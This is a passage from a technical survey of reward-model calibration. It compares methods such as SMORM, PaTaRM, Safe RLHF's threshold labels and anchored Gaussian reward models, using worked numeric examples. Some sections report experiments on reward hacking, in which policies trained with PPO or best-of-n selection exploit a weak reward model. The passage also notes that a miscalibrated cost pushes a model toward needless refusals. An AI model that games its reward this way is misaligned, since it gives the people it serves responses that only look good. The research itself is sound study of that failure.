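Adding the two losses corrects the scale, but the losses may still conflict, even with soft labels. Suppose two search results have click probabilities of 80% and 50%. The pointwise loss is lowest when each score is the log-odds of a click, which puts the scores 1.39 apart. The listwise loss is lowest when the exponentials of the scores are proportional to the click probabilities, which puts them log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 apart. Bai and colleagues replace the exponential in the listwise loss with σ, so that both losses are lowest at the same scores. They report that ranking and calibration are at least competitive with the best alternatives on public datasets, and YouTube's search system adopted the method. In a reward model, a conversion factor k can correct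 a difference in units, but not a nonlinear relation between rating points and logits.

Another approach discards the pairwise scores and keeps only the order they give. In *Improving Pointwise Predictions with a Pairwise Ranker*, Hallman at eBay calls such scores "individually meaningless" and fits a small logistic regression on the pointwise model's score and the item's rank according to the pairwise model. The combined model improved click rates in live traffic without reducing ad revenue.

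### SMORM: two heads on shared features

Reward modelers can also keep the two kinds of label apart by giving the network separate outputs. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, call their version SMORM, for joint single and multi-objective reward model. A language model converts the prompt and response into a vector of features, f(x, y). A preference head with weights w_S turns the features into one score, and a rating head with weights W_M turns them into one score per rated attribute, such as the five in HelpSteer2. Training minimizes

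−E[ log σ( w_S · ( f(x, y_w) − f(x, y_l) ) ) ] + E[ ‖ W_M f(x, y) − a ‖² ],

where the left average runs over labeled pairs, the right one over rated responses, and a is the list of ratings. The pairs and the rated responses can come from different datasets.

The rating head has its own weights, so the comparisons can still change the features that both heads use but no longer stretch the rating scale directly. The balance between the losses therefore matters less than with one output. Zhang and colleagues weighted the two losses equally by default and also tried rating weights of 0.01, 0.1 and 10. Joint training beat separate training except at the extreme weights, where the head with the lightly weighted loss did slightly worse than when trained alone.

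The team trained on either 40,000 comparisons from the public collection Unified-Feedback and the HelpSteer2 ratings, or 400,000 comparisons and UltraFeedback, which contains 240,000 responses rated by GPT models. The table gives each head's accuracy on RewardBench when trained alone and jointly. The rating head's score is the average over its attributes.

| Language model and data | Preference head alone | Preference head, joint | Rating head alone | Rating head, joint |
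|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 + HelpSteer2 | 64.2 | 71.0 | 55.8 | 65.4 |
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 + UltraFeedback | 68.2 | 72.8 | 50.6 | 63.6 |
| Mistral 7B, 40,000 + HelpSteer2 | 68.5 | 77.8 | 66.0 | 79.9 |
| Mistral 7B, 400,000 + UltraFeedback | 76.3 | 79.8 | 76.3 | 80.7 |

Joint training helped in every case, but the joint models also saw more data than either baseline. In a better test, which gave both models the same data, the team converted the HelpSteer2 ratings into comparisons and trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on both forms. The rating head's accuracy rose from 51.3% to 56.8%, and the same experiment with UltraFeedback raised it from 50.0% to 56.3%. These gains come from the training losses rather than from extra labels, but random guessing would score 50%, so the baselines had learned almost nothing useful for this benchmark.

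Zhang and colleagues also report that their 7-billion-parameter model scored 89.0%, compared with 88.8% for NVIDIA's 70-billion-parameter model trained on HelpSteer2. This version of their model uses a gating network like ArmoRM's to weight the attributes for each prompt. With the same language model and datasets, a plain average of the attributes scored 79.9%, so the learned weights account for much of the gain.

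The comparisons seem to help the rating head by reducing noise in its predictions about style. RM-Bench contains pairs of responses that share a style but differ in a key piece of information, so their complexity scores should be nearly equal. When the model was trained on ratings alone, the difference in predicted complexity within a pair had a variance of 1.29, compared with 0.83 for helpfulness. The better response scored an average of 0.08 higher for helpfulness. Joint training cut the variance to 0.11 for complexity and 0.62 for helpfulness, and raised the average helpfulness gap to 0.43.

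### Reward hacking on unfamiliar prompts

A language model trained against a reward model may produce responses that score highly without being good, which is called reward hacking. Zhang and colleagues expected a reward model trained on both comparisons and ratings of several attributes to be harder to exploit. To test this on unfamiliar prompts, they trained reward models on 80,000 comparisons from a Skywork collection and on HelpSteer2 ratings, and took the test prompts from Unified-Feedback. They judged whether responses had really improved using a larger "gold" reward model trained on all of Unified-Feedback.

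They optimized Gemma 2B with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, without a penalty for moving away from the starting model. They also optimized it with best-of-n sampling, which returns the response with the highest reward among up to 405 candidates. In both tests, SMORM's scores led to higher gold scores than the other reward models did. A reward model that also trains on generating text improved the gold score under PPO but lowered it under heavy best-of-n selection. A reward model with separate outputs for quality and length slightly improved the gold score under best-of-n but lowered it under PPO.

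Adding ratings through a separate network was less reliable. Combining separately trained preference and rating models gave steadily rising gold scores, but the combination still did worse than the preference model alone in the best-of-n test. Zhang and colleagues blame the weak rating model, which pulled down the combined score. With Mistral 7B as the base, even the ordinary preference model showed no clear reward hacking on unfamiliar prompts, so the risk of hacking comes partly from using small reward models.

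The gold judge is a pairwise reward model, so its scores for each prompt include an arbitrary offset. This matters little here because every trained model answers the same prompts, so the offsets cancel when their average scores are compared. In a separate test on familiar prompts, GPT-4o compared responses from a model trained with SMORM's preference head and a model trained with an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. It preferred the SMORM-trained model's responses 75.7% of the time and the other model's 23.8% of the time.

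### Which of SMORM's scores have a zero

SMORM's rating head is trained by regression on ratings, which fixes the zero and unit of its scores. Its preference head doesn't have the rating scale's zero or unit, because its loss contains only score differences. Sharing features between the heads doesn't change this. The feature vector has far more entries than there are heads, so training can shift the features of every response to a prompt in a direction that changes the preference score but none of the predicted ratings.

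In the running example, the rating head could give A1, A2, B1 and B2 the correct scores of 4, 3, 1 and 0 while the preference head gives them −1, −2, 6 and 5. Zhang and colleagues offer averaging the two heads as one option, but this reintroduces the free offset, so the useless B2 gets 2.5 and the excellent A1 gets 1.5.

The team's main theorem appears to rule this out. It assumes that the features are bounded, that they vary in every direction, and that higher-rated responses also tend to be preferred. It then shows that there are constants c and ε such that, for every prompt and response,

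average attribute score ≥ c × preference score − ε.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a high preference score guarantees a respectable level of quality on the attributes. But ε can be large, which weakens the guarantee, and it grows with the size of the features. In the example, B2 has a preference score of 5 and an average rating of 0, so for any c and ε that satisfy the inequality, a score of 5 guarantees a minimum rating of at most 0. Since 0 is the lowest rating on the scale, the guarantee rules out no ratings. It is no stronger for A1, which scores −1.

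A further theorem states that joint training gives both heads a lower squared error, because each kind of label adds information about the shared weights. The proof models every label, including the preference labels, as a true score plus random noise, as if annotators had rated overall quality. Real comparisons carry no information about the offset, so the theorem can't establish that the preference head's offset is right. A lemma in the same paper shows that a small error in the scores implies a small error in the predicted preferences, but the converse doesn't hold. Reward model 2 in the first section predicts every preference correctly, yet its scores have a mean squared error of 25.

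Features that help to predict ratings might still push the preference head's scores toward sensible levels, but accuracy on pairs of responses to the same prompt doesn't measure this. A developer who needs a cutoff should use the rating head and keep the preference head for ranking. A plain average of the rating head's outputs gives complexity and verbosity the same weight as helpfulness, although more of either isn't necessarily better, so the developer still has to choose the weights.

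The rating head can also show how reinforcement learning changes a model. Zhang and colleagues used theirs to score responses during PPO. When an ordinary preference model supplied the reward, complexity and verbosity rose while helpfulness, correctness and coherence fell. When SMORM's preference head supplied it, all five rose. These scores are useful for diagnosis but aren't an independent check on SMORM, because the preference head and the rating head share the same features.

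### PaTaRM: single-response scores from pairwise labels

A reward model can learn to score one response at a time without being trained on ratings. In *PaTaRM*, Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2025) train a judge, a language model that reads a prompt and one response, writes an evaluation and ends with a score. The evaluation follows a list of criteria, some shared by all tasks and others specific to the prompt. To avoid the cost of human ratings, they train the judge only on pairs in which one response is known to be better.

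For each pair, the judge writes several evaluations of the preferred response and several of the rejected one, with average scores s̄_w and s̄_l. An evaluation that gives the preferred response a score s receives a training reward of f(s − s̄_l) if s is above s̄_l, and zero otherwise. An evaluation that gives the rejected response a score s receives f(s̄_w − s) if s is below s̄_w, and zero otherwise. The function f can be constant or increase with the margin. The penalty is 0.5 for a badly formatted evaluation and 1 for an invalid score. Reinforcement learning then trains the judge to write evaluations with higher rewards.

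The rewards depend only on differences between scores for the same prompt, so, like the Bradley–Terry loss, they don't determine the prompt offset. On a scale from 1 to 10, a judge that gives A1 and B1 a 9 and A2 and B2 a 7 gets the same reward as one that gives A1 a 9, A2 a 7, B1 a 3 and B2 a 1. If f is constant, the rewards don't determine the size of the gaps either. If f increases with the margin, the judge gets the most reward by using only the two ends of the scale. A2 would then get the lowest score because it lost to A1, even though it is a good response.

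The level of the judge's scores must come from the written criteria and from what the language model had already learned about good answers. These may be a useful anchor, since a criterion such as "gives the correct time in Singapore" applies even when there is no other answer to compare. But the training includes no check on the level, and further training could shift it.

Jian and colleagues compared the judge with a Bradley–Terry model trained on the same data and from the same language model, Qwen3-8B. The Bradley–Terry model was more accurate than the judge on RewardBench (86.3% against 84.3%) but less accurate on RM-Bench (70.3% against 78.7%). Before this training, Qwen3-8B scored 78.1% on RewardBench and 71.0% on RM-Bench, so Bradley–Terry training slightly reduced accuracy on RM-Bench.

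The judge was also better at picking the best of eight responses from a small model, Qwen3-4B. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, its picks beat GPT-4.1-nano's responses 20.0% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model's picks won 14.7%, barely more than the 14.2% for a random choice. When the stronger GPT-4o-mini wrote the responses, both reward models' picks won about 59.9%. All of these tests choose among responses to one prompt, so they show that the judge ranks well but not that a score of 9 means the same thing across prompts.

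## Threshold labels: Safe RLHF and two-anchor reward models

Labeling a response safe or unsafe places it on one side of a threshold, which can serve as the zero that comparisons lack. This judgment is simpler than a rating from 0 to 4. The "neither response is valid" marks that NVIDIA discarded from HelpSteer2-Preference were judgments of this kind. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) builds its training method around such judgments because the method doesn't work without a meaningful zero score.

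### A limit on average cost

Helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict. Detailed instructions for making an illegal drug are helpful to the person who asked but harmful, and a refusal is the reverse. Dai and colleagues therefore train two models. A reward model R learns helpfulness from comparisons with the usual Bradley–Terry loss, and a cost model C gives higher scores to more harmful responses. The language model is then trained to

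maximize E[ R(x, y) ] subject to E[ C(x, y) ] ≤ b,

where b is a limit that the researchers choose. They set it to 0 in the first round of training and to −3 in the next two.

To enforce the limit, training maximizes R − λC and adjusts the weight λ along the way. λ rises when the average cost is above b, which makes harmlessness count for more, and falls when the average is below b. A cost model trained only on comparisons would make this adjustment arbitrary. Adding 2 to every cost would raise an average of −3 to −1. If that is above b, λ keeps rising and pushes the language model toward needless refusals. Subtracting 2 instead could make λ fall while the responses are still more harmful than intended.

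The researchers first wanted C ≤ 0 for every response to every prompt, but reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they limited the average of C instead. At any given λ, prompt offsets cancel in the optimal language model, as they do in ordinary RLHF. Over a fixed set of prompts, only their average affects whether the limit is met. This makes anchoring easier, because only the average offset has to be right, whereas the stricter version would have needed the correct offset for every prompt.

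The drawback is that the average cost can be low even when some responses are harmful. If 90% of responses have a cost of −4 and 10% have a cost of 6, the average is −3.

### The virtual response

Dai and colleagues had annotators check each response against 14 categories of harm, such as hate speech, privacy violation and self-harm, and label it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. The annotators then ranked pairs of responses to the same prompt by harmlessness and, separately, by helpfulness.

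Let y_w be the more harmful response of a pair and y_l the less harmful one. Let s be +1 for a response labeled harmful and −1 for one labeled safe. The loss for the pair is

L = −log σ( C(y_w) − C(y_l) ) − log σ( s_w C(y_w) ) − log σ( s_l C(y_l) ).

The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss. To justify the other two, the researchers imagine a virtual response y₀ that lies exactly on the boundary between safe and harmful and has a cost of 0. Under the Bradley–Terry model, annotators would judge y more harmful than y₀ with probability σ(C(y) − 0) = σ(C(y)). A "harmful" label then counts as a win for y over y₀, and a "safe" label as a loss. Nobody has to write y₀, since the loss uses only its cost. Because every response is compared with y₀, it links responses to different prompts that annotators never compared directly, as a common opponent links chess players who have never met.

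The same idea fixes the zero in the running example. Suppose annotators mark each response as acceptable or not, the line lies at a rating of 2, and one rating point equals one logit. With logistic noise, a response with rating q is marked acceptable with probability σ(q − 2):

| Response | Deserved rating | Marked acceptable | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 4 | 88% | +2 |
| A2 | 3 | 73% | +1 |
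| B1 | 1 | 27% | −1 |
| B2 | 0 | 12% | −2 |

Training recovers a score equal to the log-odds of the acceptance rate. If a share p of annotators accepts a response with reward r, the expected loss is −p log σ(r) − (1 − p) log σ(−r). Its slope in r is σ(r) − p, which is zero only at r = log( p/(1 − p) ), so adding a prompt offset or global constant to the correct scores would raise the loss. Reward model 2 from the first section gave B1 a score of 6. The loss at that score is 4.39, compared with 0.58 at the correct score of −1.

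The scores are the deserved ratings minus 2. A filter that keeps every response with a positive score keeps A1 and A2, and a score of 0 means half of the annotators would accept the response. The scores measure where each response falls relative to the line, which is chosen in the guidelines. With the line at 3 instead of 2, the scores would be 1, 0, −2 and −3.

A yes/no label contains less information than a good rating. For a response exactly on the line, one label determines the level about as well as one rating with a standard deviation of 2 points. For A1, which nearly everyone accepts, one label is equivalent to a rating with a standard deviation of about 3 points. Most of the information labels can provide therefore comes from responses near the line.

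With a single safety label per response, the loss determines the sign of a score much better than its size. If one of two safe responses is slightly more harmful than the other, costs of −t and −2t fit both safety labels and the comparison, and the loss keeps falling toward zero as t grows. The penalty on squared scores that Dai and colleagues added from the second round on also limits this growth.

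### One noise level for two kinds of judgment

The loss assumes that judging whether a response crosses the line is as noisy as choosing between two responses, which may not be true. If the yes/no judgments are twice as noisy as the comparisons, the acceptance rates in the example become 73%, 62%, 38% and 27%, which correspond to scores of 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1. These scores put A1 and A2 half a logit apart, while the comparisons put them one logit apart.

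Fitting both kinds of label with equal weight gives A1 a score of 1.19, A2 0.35, B1 −0.35 and B2 −1.19. The zero is still in the right place, but the distances from it are wrong. This matters in Safe RLHF because a limit of −3 is a distance from zero. Annotators would label a response with a cost of −3 harmful about 5% of the time only if the noise levels match. A developer could correct a mismatch with a conversion factor like the one between rating points and logits, replacing σ(sC) with σ(ksC). Fitting k to the data would give 0.5 here.

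*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that, under the annotation procedure Safe RLHF follows, two annotators gave the same safe/unsafe label 81.7% of the time but agreed on which of two responses was less harmful only 60.9% of the time. This doesn't establish that the safe/unsafe question is less noisy, because responses may simply lie further from the safe/unsafe threshold than from each other. Under a single logistic noise level, we would expect 82% agreement for responses about 2.2 logits from the threshold and 61% for pairs about one logit apart.

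The two kinds of label are also not independent. Ji and colleagues required annotators to rank every safe response above every harmful one, so when the labels of a pair differ, they settle the comparison. This sounds as if it would inflate the gaps, but under the logistic model it doesn't. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that two responses get a "safe" label. If exactly one of them gets it, the odds that it is the first are

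p₁(1 − p₂) / ( p₂(1 − p₁) ) = exp(r₁ − r₂),

where r₁ and r₂ are their scores. These are the odds that the Bradley–Terry model assigns to the comparison anyway. The forced ranking therefore leaves the best-fitting scores unchanged, as long as both kinds of judgment have the same noise. It does mean that these comparisons repeat what the labels already contain, so the dataset holds less evidence than its size suggests.

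Annotators can also disagree about where the threshold is. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) had language models label BeaverTails responses and found that any two models gave conflicting labels on 10% to 20% of the samples, even when both came from the same family. If a project hires stricter annotators or uses a stricter model, the zero point shifts for every prompt.

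### What Safe RLHF achieved

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small open model that answered their test prompts harmfully about half the time. They ran three rounds of labeling and training. In each round, the current model generated three to six responses per prompt, and 70 annotators, chosen by a test from about 200 candidates, labeled them. Before the second and third rounds, the researchers also wrote prompts designed to provoke harmful answers.

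The cost models ranked 74% to 76% of test pairs correctly. The sign of the cost matched the safety label for 95.6% of responses in the first round, but for only 84.5% and 85.9% in the later rounds. One likely reason is that the language model had become safer and the prompts trickier, so more responses lay close to the boundary between safe and unsafe. A zero threshold that works on an early model's responses therefore needs to be checked on a later model's.

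The share of responses that annotators labeled harmful fell from 53.1% to 2.45% over the three rounds. In human evaluations, the final model also gained 364 Elo points in helpfulness and 238 in harmlessness.

Asking about the two qualities separately also raised agreement among annotators, to 69.0% on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference.

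It is less clear how much of this success comes from the sign term. Dai and colleagues compared Safe RLHF with training on R − νC at a fixed weight ν, for seven values of ν from 0.01 to 100. Very high and very low weights improved one quality but worsened the other, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than Safe RLHF. They also trained with a cost from a safety classifier that had learned only from the yes/no labels, without the comparisons. This improved harmlessness much less than the full cost model did, so the comparisons matter.

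Dai and colleagues did not train a cost model on comparisons alone and then use it with the adjustable λ. They argue that without the classification terms the method falls back to fixed weights, because there would be no reliable signal for when to raise λ. The argument is sound, but their experiments therefore show only the benefit of adjusting λ, which the cost model's zero point makes possible. They don't show how accurate the zero point has to be.

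Later work suggests that Safe RLHF's cost model had room for improvement. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) trained language models with every combination of two cost models and two training objectives, and people judged the responses:

| Cost model | Training objective | Judged safe | Judged safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | replacement | 70.3% | 63.0% |
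| replacement | Safe RLHF | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| replacement | replacement | 93.6% | 90.3% |

Replacing only the cost model raised the safe share by 11 points, more than replacing only the objective. The paper was promoting both replacements. Replacing the cost model changes the ranking of responses as well as the zero point.

### The Gaussian reward model

Safe RLHF, like the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that judgments of every response are equally noisy. If 60% of annotators prefer one response to another, such a model can only represent the split as a small gap in reward. The same split could also come from a considerable gap in average quality between two responses that people disagree about strongly.

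A Gaussian reward model predicts two numbers for each response, a mean r and a spread s. It assumes that people's judgments of the response follow a normal distribution with mean r and standard deviation s. If the judgments of two responses are independent, the probability that someone prefers the first is

Φ( (r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a spread of 1 for both responses, a 60/40 split implies that the means are 0.36 apart. With a spread of 3, it implies that they are 1.07 apart.

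Predicting a spread as well as a mean for each response adds a second ambiguity to the scores. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that two changes leave every preference probability the same. One is adding a constant to all the means, as with Bradley–Terry. The other is multiplying all the means and spreads by the same positive number, which cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. For example, means of 4 and 3 with spreads of 1 predict that 76% of people prefer the first response, and so do means of 40 and 30 with spreads of 10.

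Fang and colleagues state this for one constant and one factor shared by all prompts. When annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, each prompt can have its own constant and factor. Bradley–Terry fixed one unit by convention for all prompts together, but here the unit is undetermined for each prompt separately. If a prompt has only two responses, a single win rate is the only evidence about four numbers.

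### How two thresholds recover the mean and the spread

The remedy is to ask whether each response clears two thresholds, a low one τ₁ and a high one τ₂. This amounts to sorting responses into bad, normal and good. Let q₁ and q₂ be the shares of people who place a given response above τ₁ and above τ₂. Under the Gaussian model,

q₁ = Φ( (r − τ₁)/s ) and q₂ = Φ( (r − τ₂)/s ).

Applying the inverse of Φ to each share gives z₁ = Φ⁻¹(q₁) and z₂ = Φ⁻¹(q₂), so that

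r − τ₁ = s z₁ and r − τ₂ = s z₂.

Subtracting one equation from the other eliminates r and leaves τ₂ − τ₁ = s(z₁ − z₂). The spread and the mean follow:

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s z₁.

For example, suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and 93.3% of people place a response above the low one and 30.9% above the high one. Then z₁ = 1.5 and z₂ = −0.5, so the spread is 2/2 = 1 and the mean is −1 + 1.5 = 0.5. The low threshold alone would not determine both values, because it gives only (r + 1)/s = 1.5, which a mean of 2 and a spread of 2 also satisfy. Safe RLHF needs only one threshold because it fixes the spread in advance.

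The numbers −1 and 1 are conventions that set the zero and the unit for every prompt, so one unit of reward is half the distance between the two lines. The choice of lines matters because, as Fang and colleagues point out, the two labels become nearly redundant if the lines are too close together, and almost every response falls on the same side if they are too extreme.

The formula also needs accurate shares. If ten people judged the response in the example, there is about a 50% chance that all ten would place it above the low threshold, and the formula would then return a spread of 0. No project collects enough labels per response to avoid this, so the method relies on a network that pools evidence from many similar responses.

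The model also assumes that the judgments of two compared responses are independent draws with the same spreads that govern the threshold labels. Ordinary annotation can violate this assumption, because part of the spread comes from some annotators being stricter than others, and an annotator's strictness cancels when the same person compares two responses. Suppose two responses have means one point apart and variances of 1, half of which comes from strictness. The model predicts that 76% of people prefer the better one, but the true share is 84%. Fitting the threshold and comparison labels together then distorts the spreads, the means or both.

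### Training with two anchors

Fang and colleagues train one network with two output layers, one for the mean and one for the variance. The loss for the comparisons uses soft labels. If a share p of annotators prefers the first response, and z is the difference between the means divided by √(s₁² + s₂²), the loss is

L_pref = −p log Φ(z) − (1 − p) log( 1 − Φ(z) ).

The loss for the anchor labels is the negative log-probability of the label that a response received:

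- bad, with probability 1 − q₁
- normal, with probability q₁ − q₂
- good, with probability q₂

For the response in the example, these probabilities are 6.7%, 62.4% and 30.9%. The total loss is L_pref + λL_anc, averaged over each dataset, with λ = 0.1.

The team proves that the estimated means and spreads converge to the true ones at a rate that depends on the size of the smaller of the two datasets. If a project has few anchor labels, collecting more comparisons therefore doesn't improve this guarantee.

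The experiments use four datasets in which several annotators judged each pair: MultiPref (about 8,000 pairs), HelpSteer2 (9,000), HelpSteer3 (20,000) and PersonalLLM (40,000). In PersonalLLM the "annotators" are ten reward models, and each model's vote goes to the response it scores higher. The team counted a tie as half a vote for each response and dropped evenly split pairs.

None of the four comes with the good, normal and bad labels that the method needs, so the team generated three sets of labels, one with the open reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B and one each with the language models DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash acting as judges. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench for reward models built on the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2.

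| Training data | Bradley–Terry, soft labels | Bradley–Terry, majority labels | Gaussian, no anchors | Skywork anchors | V4-Pro anchors | V4-Flash anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 44.7 | 58.6 | 48.1 | 67.0 | 55.6 | 58.6 |
| HelpSteer2 | 72.2 | 73.5 | 68.7 | 74.9 | 73.5 | 72.7 |
| HelpSteer3 | 69.1 | 64.8 | 65.7 | 71.6 | 70.0 | 71.5 |
| PersonalLLM | 71.3 | 68.6 | 70.6 | 71.7 | 71.7 | 70.3 |

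The Gaussian model without anchors does no better than Bradley–Terry overall, which fits the claim that a second output is of little use if the data can't determine it. Anchors improve results a lot on MultiPref, where soft-label Bradley–Terry training did worse than guessing, but by three points or less elsewhere.

Results were similar for larger models. With 3 billion parameters, compared with soft-label Bradley–Terry, anchors raised accuracy from 71.7% to between 78.4% and 82.1% on MultiPref, and from 79.4% to between 79.9% and 83.8% on HelpSteer3. With 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2, the Gaussian model already scored 88.2% without anchors, and the three anchored versions scored between 87.6% and 88.8%.

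The gains are less consistent on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences. The 3-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref with Skywork anchors scored 56.3% there, below Bradley–Terry's 59.3%.

Anchor labels on only some of the responses seem to suffice. The team varied the share of labeled responses from 10% to 100% in the 1-billion-parameter models. With half of the responses labeled, accuracy on RewardBench dropped only a little and still exceeded nearly all the baselines. In a simulation with known means and spreads, accuracy kept improving as the share of labeled responses grew.

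The anchored models also did best when used to pick the best of up to 64 responses and to train a small language model with PPO, as judged by a larger reward model, UltraRM-13b. UltraRM's scores soon fell for the language models trained with PPO on the Gaussian model without anchors or the Bradley–Terry model with majority labels, a sign of reward hacking. Scoring responses by their mean minus a multiple of their spread gave better picks than using the mean alone, so avoiding responses whose quality is uncertain seems to help.

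### Where the gains come from

Most of these tests don't depend on the zero or the unit that the anchors fix. RewardBench, PPE-P and picking the best of several responses all rank responses to the same prompt, so prompt offsets cancel. Multiplying a prompt's means and spreads by the same factor doesn't change the rankings either, even those based on mean minus spread. PPO is the exception, because its fixed penalty for moving away from the starting model makes the unit matter.

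Anchors could still improve the rankings by determining the relative spreads of a prompt's responses, which two-response comparisons do not determine. The simpler explanation is that the anchor labels added new information about quality. Skywork's model, which supplied one set of labels, scores 93.1% on RewardBench, far above any model in the table. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores 86.1% and V4-Flash 81.7%. The Bradley–Terry and Gaussian baselines did not train on labels from these stronger judges. A fairer baseline would have been a Bradley–Terry model that also trained on those labels, for example by squared error.

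Trained on HelpSteer3 with labels from the judge V4-Flash, the anchored 3-billion-parameter model scored 83.8%, two points above V4-Flash itself. So the comparisons and the labels complement each other, as the ratings and comparisons did in SMORM.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, which Fang and colleagues call the closest earlier work, uses a model that predicts a probability for each of several ordered ratings. The probability that one response beats another is the probability that its rating is higher. Training such a model on comparisons alone pushes winning responses toward the top rating and losing responses toward the bottom, even when the losing response is good, like A2.

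To prevent this, the paper divides the scale into bad, normal and good regions and trains the model to keep each response's probability in the region matching its quality label. Within a region, the preferred response still moves to the upper end and the rejected one to the lower end. A1 and A2 would both count as good, but their positions inside that region would show which one won and little about how good they are.

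In the paper's tests on four sizes of model, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, adding the quality labels raised the average over three benchmarks by 0.3 to 1.0 points and lowered accuracy on RewardBench by 0.2 to 2.4 points. We should expect roughly this if anchors fix the level of scores and benchmarks test only their order. The much larger gains in some of Fang and colleagues' experiments therefore probably came more from the strength of the judges than from identification, although their models were also smaller and had more room to improve.

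### Anchors taken from other models

The proof that two thresholds identify the mean and the spread assumes that the labels come from people's judgments. In the experiments, the labels came from other models' scores, which may have their own arbitrary offset for each prompt.

For each source, the team scored the responses, subtracted the average score over the training set, and placed the two thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles. Subtracting one average removes the global constant but leaves each prompt's offset. With percentile thresholds, a quarter of the responses also always count as bad and a quarter as good, whatever the dataset's overall quality.

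Applying this recipe to the running example shows the danger. If the deserved ratings of 4, 3, 1 and 0 supply the scores, A1 is labeled good, B2 is labeled bad, and the other two are normal. If reward model 2 supplies them, with scores of −1, −2, 6 and 5, the labels are different:

| Response | Deserved rating | Label from deserved ratings | Label from reward model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 4 | good | normal |
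| A2 | 3 | normal | bad |
| B1 | 1 | normal | good |
| B2 | 0 | bad | normal |

A network trained on the last column would converge to a unique set of means, as the theorem guarantees, but those means would order the prompts as reward model 2 does. Identification makes the answer unique, but whether that answer is correct depends on the labels.

The Skywork labels are the most exposed to this problem because the Skywork model was trained on comparisons. Its offsets probably carry some information about quality. But if they vary between HelpSteer2 prompts as much as the offsets of other released reward models do, training on the anchors would teach differences that human raters don't see.

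The DeepSeek judges' scores are more likely to have a real zero. Each judge reads one response at a time and scores it from 1 to 10 on six criteria, including whether it follows the instructions and whether its claims are accurate. The team then combines the six scores with fixed weights. These criteria apply across prompts, but a judge may still be more lenient on some kinds of prompt, such as those where it can't spot errors.

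The spreads are even harder to interpret than the means. In the theory, people disagree about whether a response clears a threshold, and the amount of disagreement reveals the spread. A single model's score gives each response only one label, so there is no disagreement to measure. For a response that is always labeled normal, the anchor loss is lowest when the mean lies between the thresholds and the spread shrinks to zero, but comparisons that divide annotators push the spread up. The trained spread is therefore a compromise between how predictable the judge's labels are and how much annotators disagreed. Fang and colleagues show that anchors weaken the correlation between predicted means and spreads, and they take this as a sign that the model now separates quality from uncertainty. They may be right, but the correlation would also weaken if the labels had changed what the spread measures.

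Their robustness test doesn't address the objection either. In the simulation, they replaced up to 40% of the anchor labels with random wrong ones, and the anchored model still beat the Gaussian model without anchors. Random errors largely average out, whereas a false prompt offset moves all the labels for that prompt in the same direction.

A developer could test this directly with HelpSteer2 by cutting its human ratings at two levels to get anchor labels from people. The dataset has several ratings per response, which would supply some of the disagreement that the theory requires. The developer could also compare the existing models' predicted means with the human ratings across prompts, and count the responses that scored above the upper threshold but that people had rated 0 or 1.

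## Comparisons across prompts and classification of single responses

Absolute labels from people or other models can make the scores of all responses to a prompt too high or too low. A developer can instead ask annotators to compare answers to different prompts, for instance by judging whether one answer serves its question better than another serves a different question. These comparisons link the prompts' scales, which ordinary preference data leave separate.

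### One link between two prompts

In the running example, 88% of annotators prefer A2, prompt A's weaker answer, to B1, prompt B's stronger one. Because the two responses answer different prompts, the offsets no longer cancel:

[ r(A2) + C(A) ] − [ r(B1) + C(B) ] = r(A2) − r(B1) + C(A) − C(B).

Because 88% of annotators prefer A2, this total is 2. The same-prompt comparisons already showed that A1's reward is one point higher than A2's and B1's is one point higher than B2's, so all the distances between the four rewards are now fixed. Reward model 1 from the first section predicts that 27% of annotators prefer A2, and reward model 2 predicts 0.03%, so the new comparison rules out both.

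The global constant is still undetermined. This doesn't matter to a developer who keeps the best 30% of a pool of responses, but a filter that keeps every response scoring above 2 depends on the constant. One accurate rating would be enough to determine it.

A link is most precise when the two answers are close in quality. With 100 annotators, comparing A2 with B1 measures the difference in level with a standard error of about 0.3 logits. For A1 and B2, where 98% prefer A1, the standard error is about 0.75 logits. There is also a 16% chance that all 100 choose A1, in which case the best-fitting gap is infinite.

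When both items in each pair belong to the same prompt, asking which pair differs more can help set a common unit across prompts, but it doesn't link the prompts' levels. *Improving Maximum Likelihood Difference Scaling method to measure inter content scale* (2022) compares the difference between two versions of one picture with the difference between two versions of another. Kaufmann and colleagues rank comparisons by how strong the preference seems, judging for example by how quickly the annotator answered.

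### Connecting every prompt

In a graph of the comparisons, each response is a point, and a line joins any two responses that annotators have compared. The comparisons determine every reward up to the global constant only if this graph is connected, meaning that a path of lines leads from any response to any other. Ordinary preference data compare only responses to the same prompt, so the graph has a separate piece for each prompt. Connecting 10,000 prompts with two responses each takes at least 9,999 comparisons across prompts, which nearly doubles the total number of comparisons.

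A project that picks the links at random needs more of them. With 10,000 random links, about 14% of the prompts would have none, and connecting all the prompts would take roughly 46,000 links.

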